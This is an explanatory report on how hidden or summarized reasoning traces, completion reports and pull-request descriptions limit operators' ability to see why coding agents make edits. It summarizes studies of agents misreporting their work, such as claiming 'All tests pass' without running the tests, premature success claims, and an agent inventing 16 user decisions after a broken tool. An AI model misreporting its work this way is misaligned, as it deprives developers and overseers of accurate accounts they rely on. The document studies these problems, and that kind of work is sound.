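Operators of commercial agents can't measure what happens inside the model, and they usually can't read its reasoning trace either. The model writes the trace on the provider's servers, where the provider encrypts it and may have another model summarize it. The coding tool's settings then determine whether the operator sees that summary. Even a reason stated faithfully in the trace can be changed or lost before the operator sees it.

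### What the providers return

Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, describes the format for Claude. When the model reasons, the response includes a "thinking block" with a field for readable text and a signature that holds an encrypted copy of the full trace. The readable text is always a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the unencrypted trace. On Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's other recent models, the text field is empty unless the developer asks for the summary.

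The model continues from the full text. The harness sends the encrypted copy back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it to rebuild the prompt, so a later edit can depend on reasoning the operator never saw. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-system experiment, outdated notes in the trace led an agent to move locked files. An operator of a commercial agent would have no readable record of such a note. The operator also couldn't test its effect by rewriting it, because the server ignores any text a developer puts in the empty field.

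OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, which was written for GPT-5.5 and earlier models, and Google's Gemini API guide describe similar arrangements. The last row of the table shows OpenAI's open-weight models for contrast.

| Models | What a developer receives by default | What a developer can ask for | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | Blocks without text, each with an encrypted copy of the trace | A summary | Withheld |
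| GPT-5.5 | A count of reasoning tokens | A summary and an encrypted copy | Withheld |
| Gemini 3 and 2.5 | A count of thinking tokens and, when the model uses tools, encrypted signatures | A summary | Withheld |
| gpt-oss, on the developer's own computers | The full trace | A summary, if the developer adds a summarizer | Readable |

According to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas Claude 4 models return a summary. An outside researcher could therefore read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full thinking after giving it a hint, but can't do the same with a current Claude model.

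Open-weight models don't have this restriction, because anyone who runs one can read the trace it generates. That is why much of the evidence on reasoning traces comes from DeepSeek and Qwen models. No second model has rewritten their traces, but an operator who reads one in full may still miss an influence that the model didn't write down. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, a guide from a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reports that most models and providers make the reasoning available.

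### Why providers withhold the trace

Anthropic's main stated reason is preventing distillation, which means training a new model on another model's output. Its *Preserved thinking* warns that a model trained on Claude's reasoning could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. Anthropic adds that traces can contain private information, which encryption protects if someone shares or leaks a transcript.

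OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for withholding raw reasoning. Its guide for developers who run gpt-oss, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, gives more detail. The guide warns that the raw text may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions to the model. It recommends showing end users a summary instead, as OpenAI does in its own products, where a summarizer model also blocks harmful content.

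Hiding the developer's instructions from the operator can conflict with explaining an edit, because those instructions are part of the prompt and may well have driven the edit. Suppose a coding tool's developer tells the agent, in text the operator can't see, never to add new dependencies. The agent then writes 60 lines of date-handling code instead of importing a library. A summary that keeps the instruction hidden has to omit the reason or give another one.

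### What coding tools put on the screen

A coding tool can hide even the summary. *Settings Best Practice*, a guide to Claude Code from spring 2026, lists a setting called `showThinkingSummaries` that is off by default. According to the guide, an interactive session then shows only a collapsed stub in place of the summary. The Claude Code user dsebastien traces this default to version 2.1.69 and explains that skipping the summaries reduces waiting time. Neither source is official, and the default may have changed since.

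OpenAI's Codex has a setting for the length of its reasoning summaries. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* lists "auto", "concise", "detailed" and "none", and uses "auto" in the example. *Codex CLI Output Control* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two other switches, one to hide the agent's reasoning and one to show it raw. OpenAI's hosted models don't return raw reasoning, so the second switch can be useful only with a model that does.

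The session log on the operator's own machine doesn't contain the readable reasoning either. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching his Claude Code session files for the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. He warns readers to consider this before they promise anyone an audit trail. His warning is sound, since the file can show which commands the agent ran but not the agent's reasoning trace. But he also calls the hidden text the thinking that drove the model's actions, and even a raw trace can omit something that influenced them.

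When Copilot's agent runs on a commercial model whose reasoning trace is hidden, the "internal reasoning" in its session logs would normally be a summary of that trace or a message the model wrote for the user.

Such messages can also look like reasoning. Recent Claude models can write a short progress update before a tool call, saying what they have found and what they will do next. In Anthropic's example, the model reports that the code for retrying a login doesn't renew an expired token, and says it will edit `auth.py` to fix this. Such an update gives a rationale just before the edit. The model writes it for the person watching, but it comes in a thinking block, and the developer receives a summary of it rather than the original. If the developer has also turned on reasoning summaries, nothing in the response distinguishes the two. By default both are empty, and Anthropic's *What’s new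 in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that an application that used to display these updates will no longer show them between tool calls.

### What summarizing can do to a reason

Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the model's thinking, but the sentence that shows what drove a change may not look like a key idea. In the discount example, suppose the agent's trace reads: "The issue doesn't give the right totals. The test wants 50 from a price of 100, so 0.5 would do it. Maybe there's a rule about half price somewhere, I haven't seen one. Go with 0.5." The table shows three summaries of this trace that another model might write.

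| Invented summary | What happened to the reason |
|---|---|
| "I'm capping discounts at 0.5 to correct the totals on large orders." | The summarizer dropped the test. |
| "The issue and the test call for a 50% cap." | It merged two sources, although the issue gave no number. |
| "I'm applying the shop's rule that discounts stop at half price." | It turned a guess into a fact. |

The first summary is incomplete but wouldn't send the operator to the wrong place. The second would send the operator to the issue for a number it doesn't contain. The third does the most harm because it misrepresents a faithful trace. It also omits the words "I haven't seen one", which would have shown a reviewer exactly what to check.

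The third summary is also easy to mistake for the agent's own account, because the second model's summaries tend to use the first person. In OpenAI's guide, the reasoning summary for a sample question about the capital of France begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question".

Google can send rolling summaries while the model is still thinking, and Anthropic can also stream its summaries. A summarizer that works this way has to describe the start of a trace before the model has finished it. If the agent considers relying on a pricing policy, finds none and turns to the test, an early summary may present the policy as the plan. The operator would have to read to the end to learn that the agent had dropped it.

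A summary also has no part in producing the edit, since Anthropic states that the thinking model does not receive it. A summary can be faithful in the explanatory sense used earlier, by naming what drove the edit, but the edit can't depend on the summary as it can on the trace.

### The most a summary can carry

Information theory sets a limit on what even a perfect summarizer can do. Let D be the driver, T the trace and S the summary. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the summary depends on the driver only through the trace, then

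I(D; S) ≤ I(D; T).

By the data processing inequality, a summarizer that reads only the trace cannot recover a cause that left no sign in the trace.

Suppose that over many runs the test caused the cap half the time and a policy document caused it the other half. Identifying the cause in a given run then takes 1 bit of information. Suppose also that the trace mentions the test in 40% of the runs where the test was the cause and in none of the others, and that the traces are otherwise alike. The trace then provides about 0.24 bits of information about the cause. If the summarizer keeps half of those mentions, the summary provides about 0.11 bits. A better summarizer could raise this to at most 0.24 bits.

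A summary can't carry more information than the trace, but it can be easier to read. OpenAI says that a model may generate tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a hard problem, and an operator who skims that much text may miss the one sentence about the test. A short summary that keeps the sentence would be more useful in practice.

The condition behind the inequality fails if the summarizer also sees the prompt. The summarizer could then notice that the test expects 50 and that a cap of 0.5 gives exactly that, and write "I chose the cap to satisfy the test" even if the trace mentions only a business rule. The summary would then contain information about the driver that the trace lacks. The same can happen if the summarizer sees the finished patch, which may show signs of a driver that the trace omits.

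When a summary gives a reason that isn't in the trace, that reason is the summarizer's guess about what caused the edit. The guess may be good, but a summarizer with a pricing policy in its prompt could just as easily attribute the edit to that policy when something else caused it. An operator who doesn't know what the summarizer received can't tell whether a reason in the summary came from the trace or from a guess.

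### Comparing summaries with traces

Measuring these losses requires both the raw reasoning and its summary, and users of a commercial model receive at most the summary. Ozer and Nti's study of faulty tests offers some indirect evidence. They had only summaries for Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, yet most of those summaries mentioned the conflict between test and specification. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries mentioned it somewhat less often than the other models' readable traces did. The summarizer may have dropped the conflict in some runs, or the model may not have written about it in its raw reasoning.

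Summaries can therefore preserve a driver when it is as conspicuous as a failing test, but they may be more likely to omit one that takes up half a sentence in the trace. They were also far more informative than the same models' completion reports, so a tool that hides summaries by default leaves the operator with the less informative text.

In May 2025, Google replaced the raw thoughts in AI Studio, its website for trying out Gemini models, with summaries, and some users said they had lost useful information. In *Massive Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ji_LingXuan complained that the summaries lacked the depth needed to see how the model had reached a result. Others replied that they had used the raw text to find flawed assumptions and misread instructions. One recalled traces in which the model decided the user was wrong and then chose to stay polite, and said the summaries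 hid this. These are complaints from annoyed users about an older model, and nobody in the thread measured anything. But a misread instruction can drive an edit, so a summary that leaves it out can hide the reason for the change.

Researchers can properly compare raw traces and summaries by using an open-weight model. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss can hold both the raw trace and a summary in one response. A researcher could run a hint experiment on coding tasks, have a second model summarize each trace, and calculate the disclosure rate for the traces and for the summaries. If traces disclosed the hint in 70% of the cases where it changed the edit, and summaries disclosed it in 45%, summarizing would have removed more than a third of the disclosures. Repeating the experiment with a summarizer that is also given the prompt would show how often it adds reasons that aren't in the trace, and how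 many of those are correct. The results would apply only to the summarizer tested, and a commercial provider's may behave differently.

### Edits with no reasoning before them

Sometimes there is no trace to summarize. AWS says that in adaptive thinking, Claude evaluates a request's complexity and decides whether to think and how much. At high effort it almost always thinks, but at lower settings it may not. Gemini models also adjust their reasoning to the request by default, and GPT-5.5 has an effort setting of "none".

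In April 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, described such turns in a Hacker News thread about complaints that the tool had become worse. Posting as bcherny, he reported reading five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. In some turns the agent had invented facts, including a payment service's API version, part of a commit hash and a list of software packages. The model had produced no reasoning in those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had allocated too little reasoning to the faulty turns, and suggested a setting that forces a fixed reasoning budget.

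Five transcripts from one user are a small sample, and Cherny said that Anthropic was still investigating. One user in the thread found that the workaround made a huge difference, but another turned it on and posted new sessions with similar errors, including one where the agent answered without looking anything up. Missing reasoning may therefore have contributed to the inventions without being their only cause. The workaround no longer works on the newest models, since Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests for a fixed budget.

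When the model writes nothing before an edit, no written reasoning can have caused the edit. If the agent later explains where the invented version number came from, it composes that explanation only then. The edit still has causes in the prompt and the weights, but the operator has no earlier text to compare the explanation with.

An operator can't easily tell when an edit was made without reasoning, because a turn without reasoning looks much like one with hidden reasoning. A developer can check the count of reasoning tokens from OpenAI or Google. Claude produces no thinking block when it skips thinking, but a block that appears empty may hold a progress update rather than reasoning. A missing summary is even weaker evidence that the model didn't reason. Google's Japanese guide to Gemini's thinking feature, *Gemini が考えています*, says a thought may come with a signature but no summary if the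 model reasoned too little to summarize. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a reply relaying information from inside the company confirmed that the older o3 model sometimes returned no summary, particularly when the request included tools, which coding agents use constantly.

### Reconstructing a "thought process"

Some interfaces don't use the model's reasoning at all. *Beyond Autocomplete* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotLens, an add-on to the open-source coding agent Kilo Code. After the agent finishes, CopilotLens analyses the output to reconstruct the agent's "thought process" (the paper's own quotation marks). The operator first sees a list of changed files with a short account of each change. On request, a model compares one change with the whole codebase and lists the functions, classes and documents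 that "likely guided the agent's implementation", along with the coding conventions the agent followed and other ways to write the code.

Ye and colleagues designed their tool to need only the finished work, so that it can explain any agent's changes. Methods that look inside a model need access to its weights, which would rule out the leading commercial models, and their output is hard to relate to a programmer's goals. Ye and colleagues left the evaluation to later research and planned to study how the tool affects learning and developers' mental models. Such a study could find that people understand the code better and still not test whether the listed influences were real.

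In the discount example, suppose the repository has an old promotions module that sets a 50% limit, and the agent never opened it. CopilotLens might still list the module as an influence and link to the line with the limit. The link would confirm that the limit exists, but not that it affected the edit. The tool-call log could rule the module out by showing that nothing from it had entered the prompt. If the agent had opened the module, the log wouldn't be enough to tell whether it affected the edit, because agents read many files that don't change what they write.

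A reconstruction can also find a driver that the agent's own text omits. Comparing the cap with the test may show that 100 × (1 − 0.5) equals the expected total, even if the agent's trace mentions only a business rule. The information limit on summaries doesn't apply here, because the reconstruction draws on the repository itself. But the same match would appear if the cap had come from a learned convention and happened to satisfy the test. To find out where the cap came from, the operator would have to change the expected total and run the agent again.

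## Completion reports and pull-request descriptions compared with the record

Operators usually can't read the reasoning trace, but they receive a completion report. They can use the tool-call log to check the report's claims about what the agent did, but not its claims about why. Researchers who study these reports have therefore mostly measured whether agents correctly describe their actions.

Those measurements provide better evidence against an agent's reasons than for them. If an agent reports a change it never made, its reason for that change explains nothing, and the reader has grounds to doubt its other reasons. But a correct account of the work doesn't confirm the reasons given for it. In the discount example, the agent did cap discounts at 0.5, so a reviewer who compared the report with the code would find no mismatch. If the agent took 0.5 from the test but didn't report opening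 the test file, the reader would also have no grounds to suspect that the number came from there.

### Recorded sessions from real projects

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that saves each session and links it to the resulting commits. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 2 million tool calls. Two of the main studies of agents' reports used an earlier release of fewer than 6,000 sessions.

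These sessions contain real work, and the developers pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns. However, the developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and Claude Code accounts for about 69% of the data (82.9% of sessions in the earlier release), so the results may not hold for other developers or agents.

### How much of the work a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. They compared three records: the plan the agent stated (P), the log of its tool calls (L), and its final message, which they treat as its report (R). They sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as reading files, writing files and executing commands. They then measured omission, the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

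Om(L, R) = 1 − (actions in L that match a claim in R) ÷ |L|,

where |L| is the number of actions in the log. Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions where they could calculate it, so the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of logged actions that the list included. The average score was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

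Both figures depend heavily on how long the report is relative to the session. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a four-claim report on 59 actions can cover at most 6.8% of them. Even if all four claims were correct, the F1 would be only 0.13. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report has to be shorter than a log. Their measure also gives every action the same weight, so leaving out the test file that supplied the 0.5 lowers the score no more than leaving out a repeated directory listing.

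Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, avoided this problem by asking questions about the work instead of counting actions. They ran an agent on 37 real software issues, extracted facts about failures, decisions, risks and the like from the record, and turned them into 4,799 questions. A language model scored 52.0% when it read only the user's instructions and the agent's reports, and 92.7% when it had the full record. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the issue, the gap at the end was still 34.8 points.

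In one session on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent found that, with certain custom user models, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. Its reports did not convey this. More often, the agent mentioned a fact but gave too little detail to answer the question. Two human annotators attributed 55% to 59% of the gap to such cases. Restricting the comparison to questions that two language models rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions hardly changed the gap, which was 36.1 points.

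Omissions like these can hide the reason for a change. An agent may choose its final approach because two others failed, and a report that leaves out those failures may make the approach look like the obvious first choice.

### Drift toward the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether agents' reports describe what they planned rather than what they did. They measured how far the agent departed from its plan with

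Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|,

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both records, ignoring any steps in between. Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order and 1 if it carried out none. A second measure, which they call repair, compares the report with the plan and with the log:

Rep = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|.

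Repair is positive if the report fits the plan better and negative if it fits the log better.

Suppose the agent in the discount example plans to read the code, write a fix and run the tests. It reads the issue, the test and the code, then writes the cap, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it did everything it planned.

| Record | Sequence of actions |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
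| Log | read, read, read, write |
| Report | read, write, execute |

The log contains two of the three planned steps in order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. All three steps in the report appear in the plan, but only two appear in the log, so repair is also 0.33. The report accounts for two of the four logged actions, so omission is 0.5. One of the omitted actions is reading the test, which may have been the source of the cap.

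In the real sessions, agents dropped an average of 27.7% of the steps they had announced. Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was zero, and 38.7% had positive repair. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.548). Reports tended to fit the log better when agents followed their plans, and to fit the plans better when agents departed furthest from them.

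Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so it also contains anything the report shares with the plan, and repair can't be positive. More generally, repair can't exceed divergence × |P| ÷ |R|, so higher divergence allows higher repair. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, and the result hardly changed. But controlling for length doesn't remove the connection built into the formulas. A better control would be to replace each report with one from another session and measure how much of the correlation remains.

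If the drift is real, it affects reasons as well as actions. Agents often give reasons for their plans, and an agent that describes its plan in the report may repeat those reasons even if it did something else for a different reason. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not claim that agents intend to mislead, or that drift makes a report wrong about the outcome. They say they can't tell from their data why drift happens.

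### A check that failed

To calculate omission, the researchers matched claims to actions. Simple rules handled many claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the rest. The model also decided whether anything in the log supported each claim. The researchers checked 99 of these decisions by hand and agreed with only 56% of them (κ = 0.185, below any conventional threshold for acceptable agreement). The model found support for 66 of these claims, while the human coder found support for 36.

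Overall, the rules and the model classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report this figure but draw no conclusions from it, so their study does not establish how often agents make false claims. They trust the omission figure because a lenient judge would credit reports with mentioning too many actions, not too few. When checked, their method for extracting plans scored an F1 of 0.814, above the 0.75 threshold they had set beforehand.

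In one of the cases they coded by hand, the agent claimed, "All tests pass." The log shows twelve actions that read files or execute commands, and every command is a text search through the test files, so the agent never ran the tests. They might have passed, but the agent had no result to report. If it had added that it left a function alone because all tests passed, the log would have refuted that reason too, since there was no test result to influence the agent.

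### False claims in sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combining SWE-chat with sessions that developers had exported using another tool. They looked for misalignment, defined as a breakdown that the developer corrected or objected to in the conversation. A language model identified possible episodes, and a second pass removed those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Of these, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, usually a premature claim of success. In one case, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature was finished. The agent replied that all ten tasks were complete, but the developer's next message contained a database error about a missing column.

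The share of misalignment episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but misalignment as a whole became less frequent, so inaccurate reports may not have become more common. Sessions also shifted over that period toward command-line tools, where inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in code editors. The increase was not statistically significant within either group.

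In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how common false claims are from a random sample of SWE-chat sessions rather than from developers' objections. They compared 435 reports with the records of the preceding work. One researcher annotated each report and another verified the result. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. The researchers call such claims unfaithful, but here we call them inaccurate or unsupported because nobody tested what had driven the edits.

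A separate analysis classified 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated the task's success. Another category, faulty technical explanations, is more relevant to agents' stated reasons.

In one of their examples, an agent trying to fix errors about missing database tables added calls to a routine that creates tables. It wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other code looks for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine was discarding every SQL database command that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent was wrong about what its edit achieved but may have been right about why it made it, since it probably did add the calls to create the tables. A false claim about what an edit achieved is therefore weaker evidence against a stated reason than a false claim about what the agent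 did.

An audit of 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from the auditors' own work, used a much stricter standard. The auditors used a language model to find overselling, meaning messages that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than it was. They classed a case as severe only if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, and had a second model argue against each severe finding. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions.

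In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a project and record the answers for later agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each one and saved them as the user's decisions. If a later agent had followed that file, it could have explained an edit by saying that the user had asked for it. That explanation would have correctly named the instruction the agent followed, but the user had never given that instruction.

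### Pull-request descriptions

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each description a score for how well it matched the code:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

The scope score compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file score checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, changed. The task score checks whether the wording suits the type of work, such as a bug fix. A description counted as highly inconsistent if its score fell below 0.61, which was true of 406 pull requests, or 1.7%.

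The researchers tested this method on 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand. Of the descriptions it flagged, 74.2% were misaligned, but it found only 54.8% of all the misaligned ones. If those rates applied to the whole collection, about 550 descriptions, or 2.4%, would be misaligned. The rates may not apply, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover different agents, tasks and scores rather than at random.

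They also classified the problems in 432 descriptions that were partly or completely misaligned. The most common, in 45.4%, was a claim about changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes. GitHub Copilot had the highest rate of severe inconsistency, at 8.7%, and Devin had the lowest, at 0.4%.

Some of the missing changes may be unfinished work. If an agent describes its plan when it opens a pull request and then stops early, the description will claim changes that don't exist, though the agent wrote it as a plan. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty patches and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Project maintainers accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 59.4% of its others.

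The score doesn't measure reasons. A description of the discount patch that cites the nonexistent business rule could get full marks if it was a suitable length, named the right kinds of file and sounded like a bug fix.

### Explanations of patches that don't work

*ExplainBench* (2026) tests how well agents' explanations describe the code. A language model reads an agent's explanation and answers questions about what the buggy code should have done and what the agent's patch does. The benchmark scores the explanation by how many questions the model answers correctly. It ranks agents differently from SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether they can fix software issues, so an agent that is good at fixing code is not necessarily good at explaining it.

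The explanations often claimed that a patch was correct when it wasn't. The researchers built a second agent to run more tests and revise the explanations, which improved the results for every coding agent they evaluated. Extra tests can make an explanation more accurate about what a patch does, but they don't show why the agent wrote it. If the business-rule report also claimed that the discount code was correct, more tests might lead the second agent to remove that claim but leave the business rule in the report.

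### Experiments with prepared tasks

False reports appear to be less common when researchers set the tasks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and confirmed 13 exaggerated claims. Claude Code and Codex ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the researcher could check, so the problem with the "All tests pass" report did not arise. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on small repositories where a shortcut could make the job look finished. For most combinations, none of the 12 runs involved both taking the shortcut and reporting the job as done. The tasks were small and the instructions were one line long, whereas a real session may involve a long series of requests and systems that the agent can't test.

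Claims of success also seem less reliable than admissions of failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to create or improve other agents, and the researchers compared the coding agents' final reports with the record. The record did not support nine of the reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or only partial success. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output in two cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run.

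### Why the rates range from 2% to 37%

The studies counted different things, so their percentages are not estimates of a single error rate.

| Study | Rate | Share of what | What counted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Randomly sampled reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | People compared reports with the record |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 35.3%, with failed validation | Individual claims | No supporting action in the log | Rules and a language model |
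| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes that a developer objected to | Misreported status of the work | A language model read the conversation |
| Audit of 8,600 sessions | 1.8% | Sessions | Flagrant or serious overselling | A language model, with a second one as sceptic |
| Gong and colleagues | 1.7% | Pull requests | A low similarity score | A formula |

The choice of denominator alone can produce most of this range. Suppose 1,000 sessions produce one report each, and 370 of the reports contain a false or unsupported claim. Developers object to 60 of these reports and to 240 other problems, and 18 of the reports are severe cases. A researcher who checks every report will find a rate of 37%. One who studies objections will find that 60 of 300, or 20%, concern inaccurate reports. One who counts only severe cases will find them in 1.8% of sessions.

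The two highest figures in the table don't agree, although they look similar. If 35.3% of claims were unsupported, each report had four claims, and errors were independent, about 82% of reports would contain at least one. Yang and colleagues' figure was less than half of that. Errors may cluster in a few bad reports, but the studies also used different standards. Yang's team did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't run a test, whereas Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for an action in the log that supported each claim.

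The method also determines which errors a study can find. Gong and colleagues' formula can detect a mention of tests when no test file changed, but not a false statement about how a function works. Tang and colleagues could include only errors that a developer noticed and mentioned, so they missed any that developers fixed without mentioning them or never discovered.

A study based on objections is especially likely to miss false reasons. The developer in the database case noticed the false claim because the same errors came back. A false reason for a working edit produces no such error. If the discount patch gives the right totals, a developer who reads that "the business rule caps discounts at 50%" has no obvious cause to object.

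## Explanations an agent gives when asked afterwards

A developer who doubts a reason in a completion report can ask the agent directly, "Why did you cap discounts at 0.5?" The model then writes a new explanation, which can't have influenced the edit because it was written afterwards. At best, the explanation correctly describes what did influence the edit, and whether it does depends partly on how much of the earlier run the model can still access.

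### What the model has to work from

When asked why it made an edit, a language model computes its answer from its weights and the text in the conversation. If the session is still open, that text normally includes the reasoning trace. The model has no separate memory of making the edit.

Providers also cache some of the internal states the model computed from the earlier text, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The model can draw on these states when it answers, and some of them helped to produce the edit. But the cache isn't an extra record, because the same weights would produce essentially the same states from the same text. If the text changes, the states for the text after that point will differ too.

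| Who answers | Text available | What else carries over from the run |
|---|---|---|
| The same session, with its reasoning kept | Instructions, files read, reasoning trace, commands, results and messages | The weights, and internal states computed from the full text |
| The same session, with its reasoning cleared | The same, without the older reasoning | The weights, and states computed from the shortened text |
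| A new session with the same model | The repository, the diff (the changed lines) and any saved messages | The weights |
| A different model | The repository, the diff and any saved messages | Nothing |

A new session with the same model has the same trained habits, so it may be good at guessing what it would have done. A tool can also give the new session, or a different model, a log of the original session, as GitHub's chat assistant does. But a commercial agent's log usually contains at most a summary of the reasoning.

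In the discount example, suppose the trace included "The test wants 50 from a price of 100, so 0.5 would do it." If that sentence is still in the conversation, the agent can repeat it when the developer asks about the change. Otherwise, the agent has only the cap, the test and its own earlier message about a business rule. It might work out that the number fits the test, or it might repeat the business rule explanation.

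### A bug that deleted the reasoning

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described a case where agents lost their reasoning and kept working. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that on later turns the model "can see why it made the edits and tool calls it did". On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the clearing continued on every turn for the rest of the session, so each request kept only the most recent block of reasoning.

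A bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on April 10. Anthropic says Claude continued to carry out tasks "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The server's cache could not preserve the missing reasoning either, because the deletions forced the server to process the shortened text again instead of using cached states.

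If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the bug removed even the reasoning from the current turn. A user who interrupted to ask "Why are you changing that file?" could therefore have triggered the deletion of the reasoning that held the answer. Anthropic didn't study how Claude answered such questions. But Claude still had its edits and the surrounding code, which is enough to write a plausible explanation, and the user couldn't easily have told that the original reasoning was gone.

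### Explaining a choice that sampling made

An experimenter can test later explanations more strictly by setting up a case in which no earlier reason exists for the model to recall. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) did this with a guessing game and two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimenter's software supplied the "DONE", so every run of the same game reached that point with identical text and therefore an identical internal state. This meant that two runs could not hold different secret choices.

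When later asked which option it had chosen, the model gave answers spread over all ten. In another condition, the software picked one of the options by sampling and added it to the conversation. The model then favoured that option in about 99% of the continuations. When asked why it had chosen the option, it gave an explanation for the sampled one.

A random draw decided between options 7 and 3. The model may lean towards 7 in general, and a reason such as "seven feels random" might correctly describe that leaning. But no reason can explain why one run produced 7 and an identical run produced 3.

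Shkolnikov infers that a later explanation can rationalize a choice without having caused it. The model would give a fitting reason whether that reason had produced the choice or the model had built it around a choice already in the text, so the fit is not evidence for either possibility. If a developer considers the two equally likely and expects a fitting reason 99% of the time in both cases, the developer should still consider them equally likely after hearing such a reason.

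The scoring covered only which option the model said it had chosen. The model had to begin its explanation with "I chose index N because", and a rule extracted the number. The result shows that the model defended the option in the conversation, but nobody judged the reasons it gave after "because". That is enough to support the inference, though it would be useful to know whether the model gave equally confident reasons for every option.

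### Recalling a reason that someone else wrote

Models did much better in this experiment when the conversation stated a definite choice. If the prompt said the secret choice was option 8, the models put about 99.9% of their probability on 8 when asked later. If the prompt also gave a reason, that 8 is even, the models gave the same reason when asked to explain the choice. A coding agent whose trace contains its reason for an edit should therefore be able to report that reason, which is a good argument for keeping traces.

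However, the experimenter had invented both the choice and the reason. The model had never chosen option 8, but it accurately recalled a sentence from its prompt and explained the choice as its own. Similarly, if a coding agent's trace contains the false claim about a business rule, the agent will probably repeat it when asked. The answer will then match the trace, but it isn't independent evidence, because the model copied it from the trace.

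Most edits are less arbitrary than a pick from ten numbers, because the agent has usually written some reasoning first. But a patch also contains many small choices that this reasoning didn't determine, such as the name of a helper function or whether the cap goes inside the total calculation or just before it. Two runs from the same prompt may differ on these choices only because of sampling. If a developer asks about one of these choices, the agent may well cite a design principle, and it might have cited a different one if it had made the opposite choice.

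### Choices that someone has swapped

People also give reasons for their choices that did not drive those choices. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position as a reason.

Later psychologists tested for "choice blindness" by secretly swapping people's choices and asking them to justify the option they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used this method with 50 people choosing the better of two AI responses, and they failed to detect 91% of 200 swaps. After a swap, one person who had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate".

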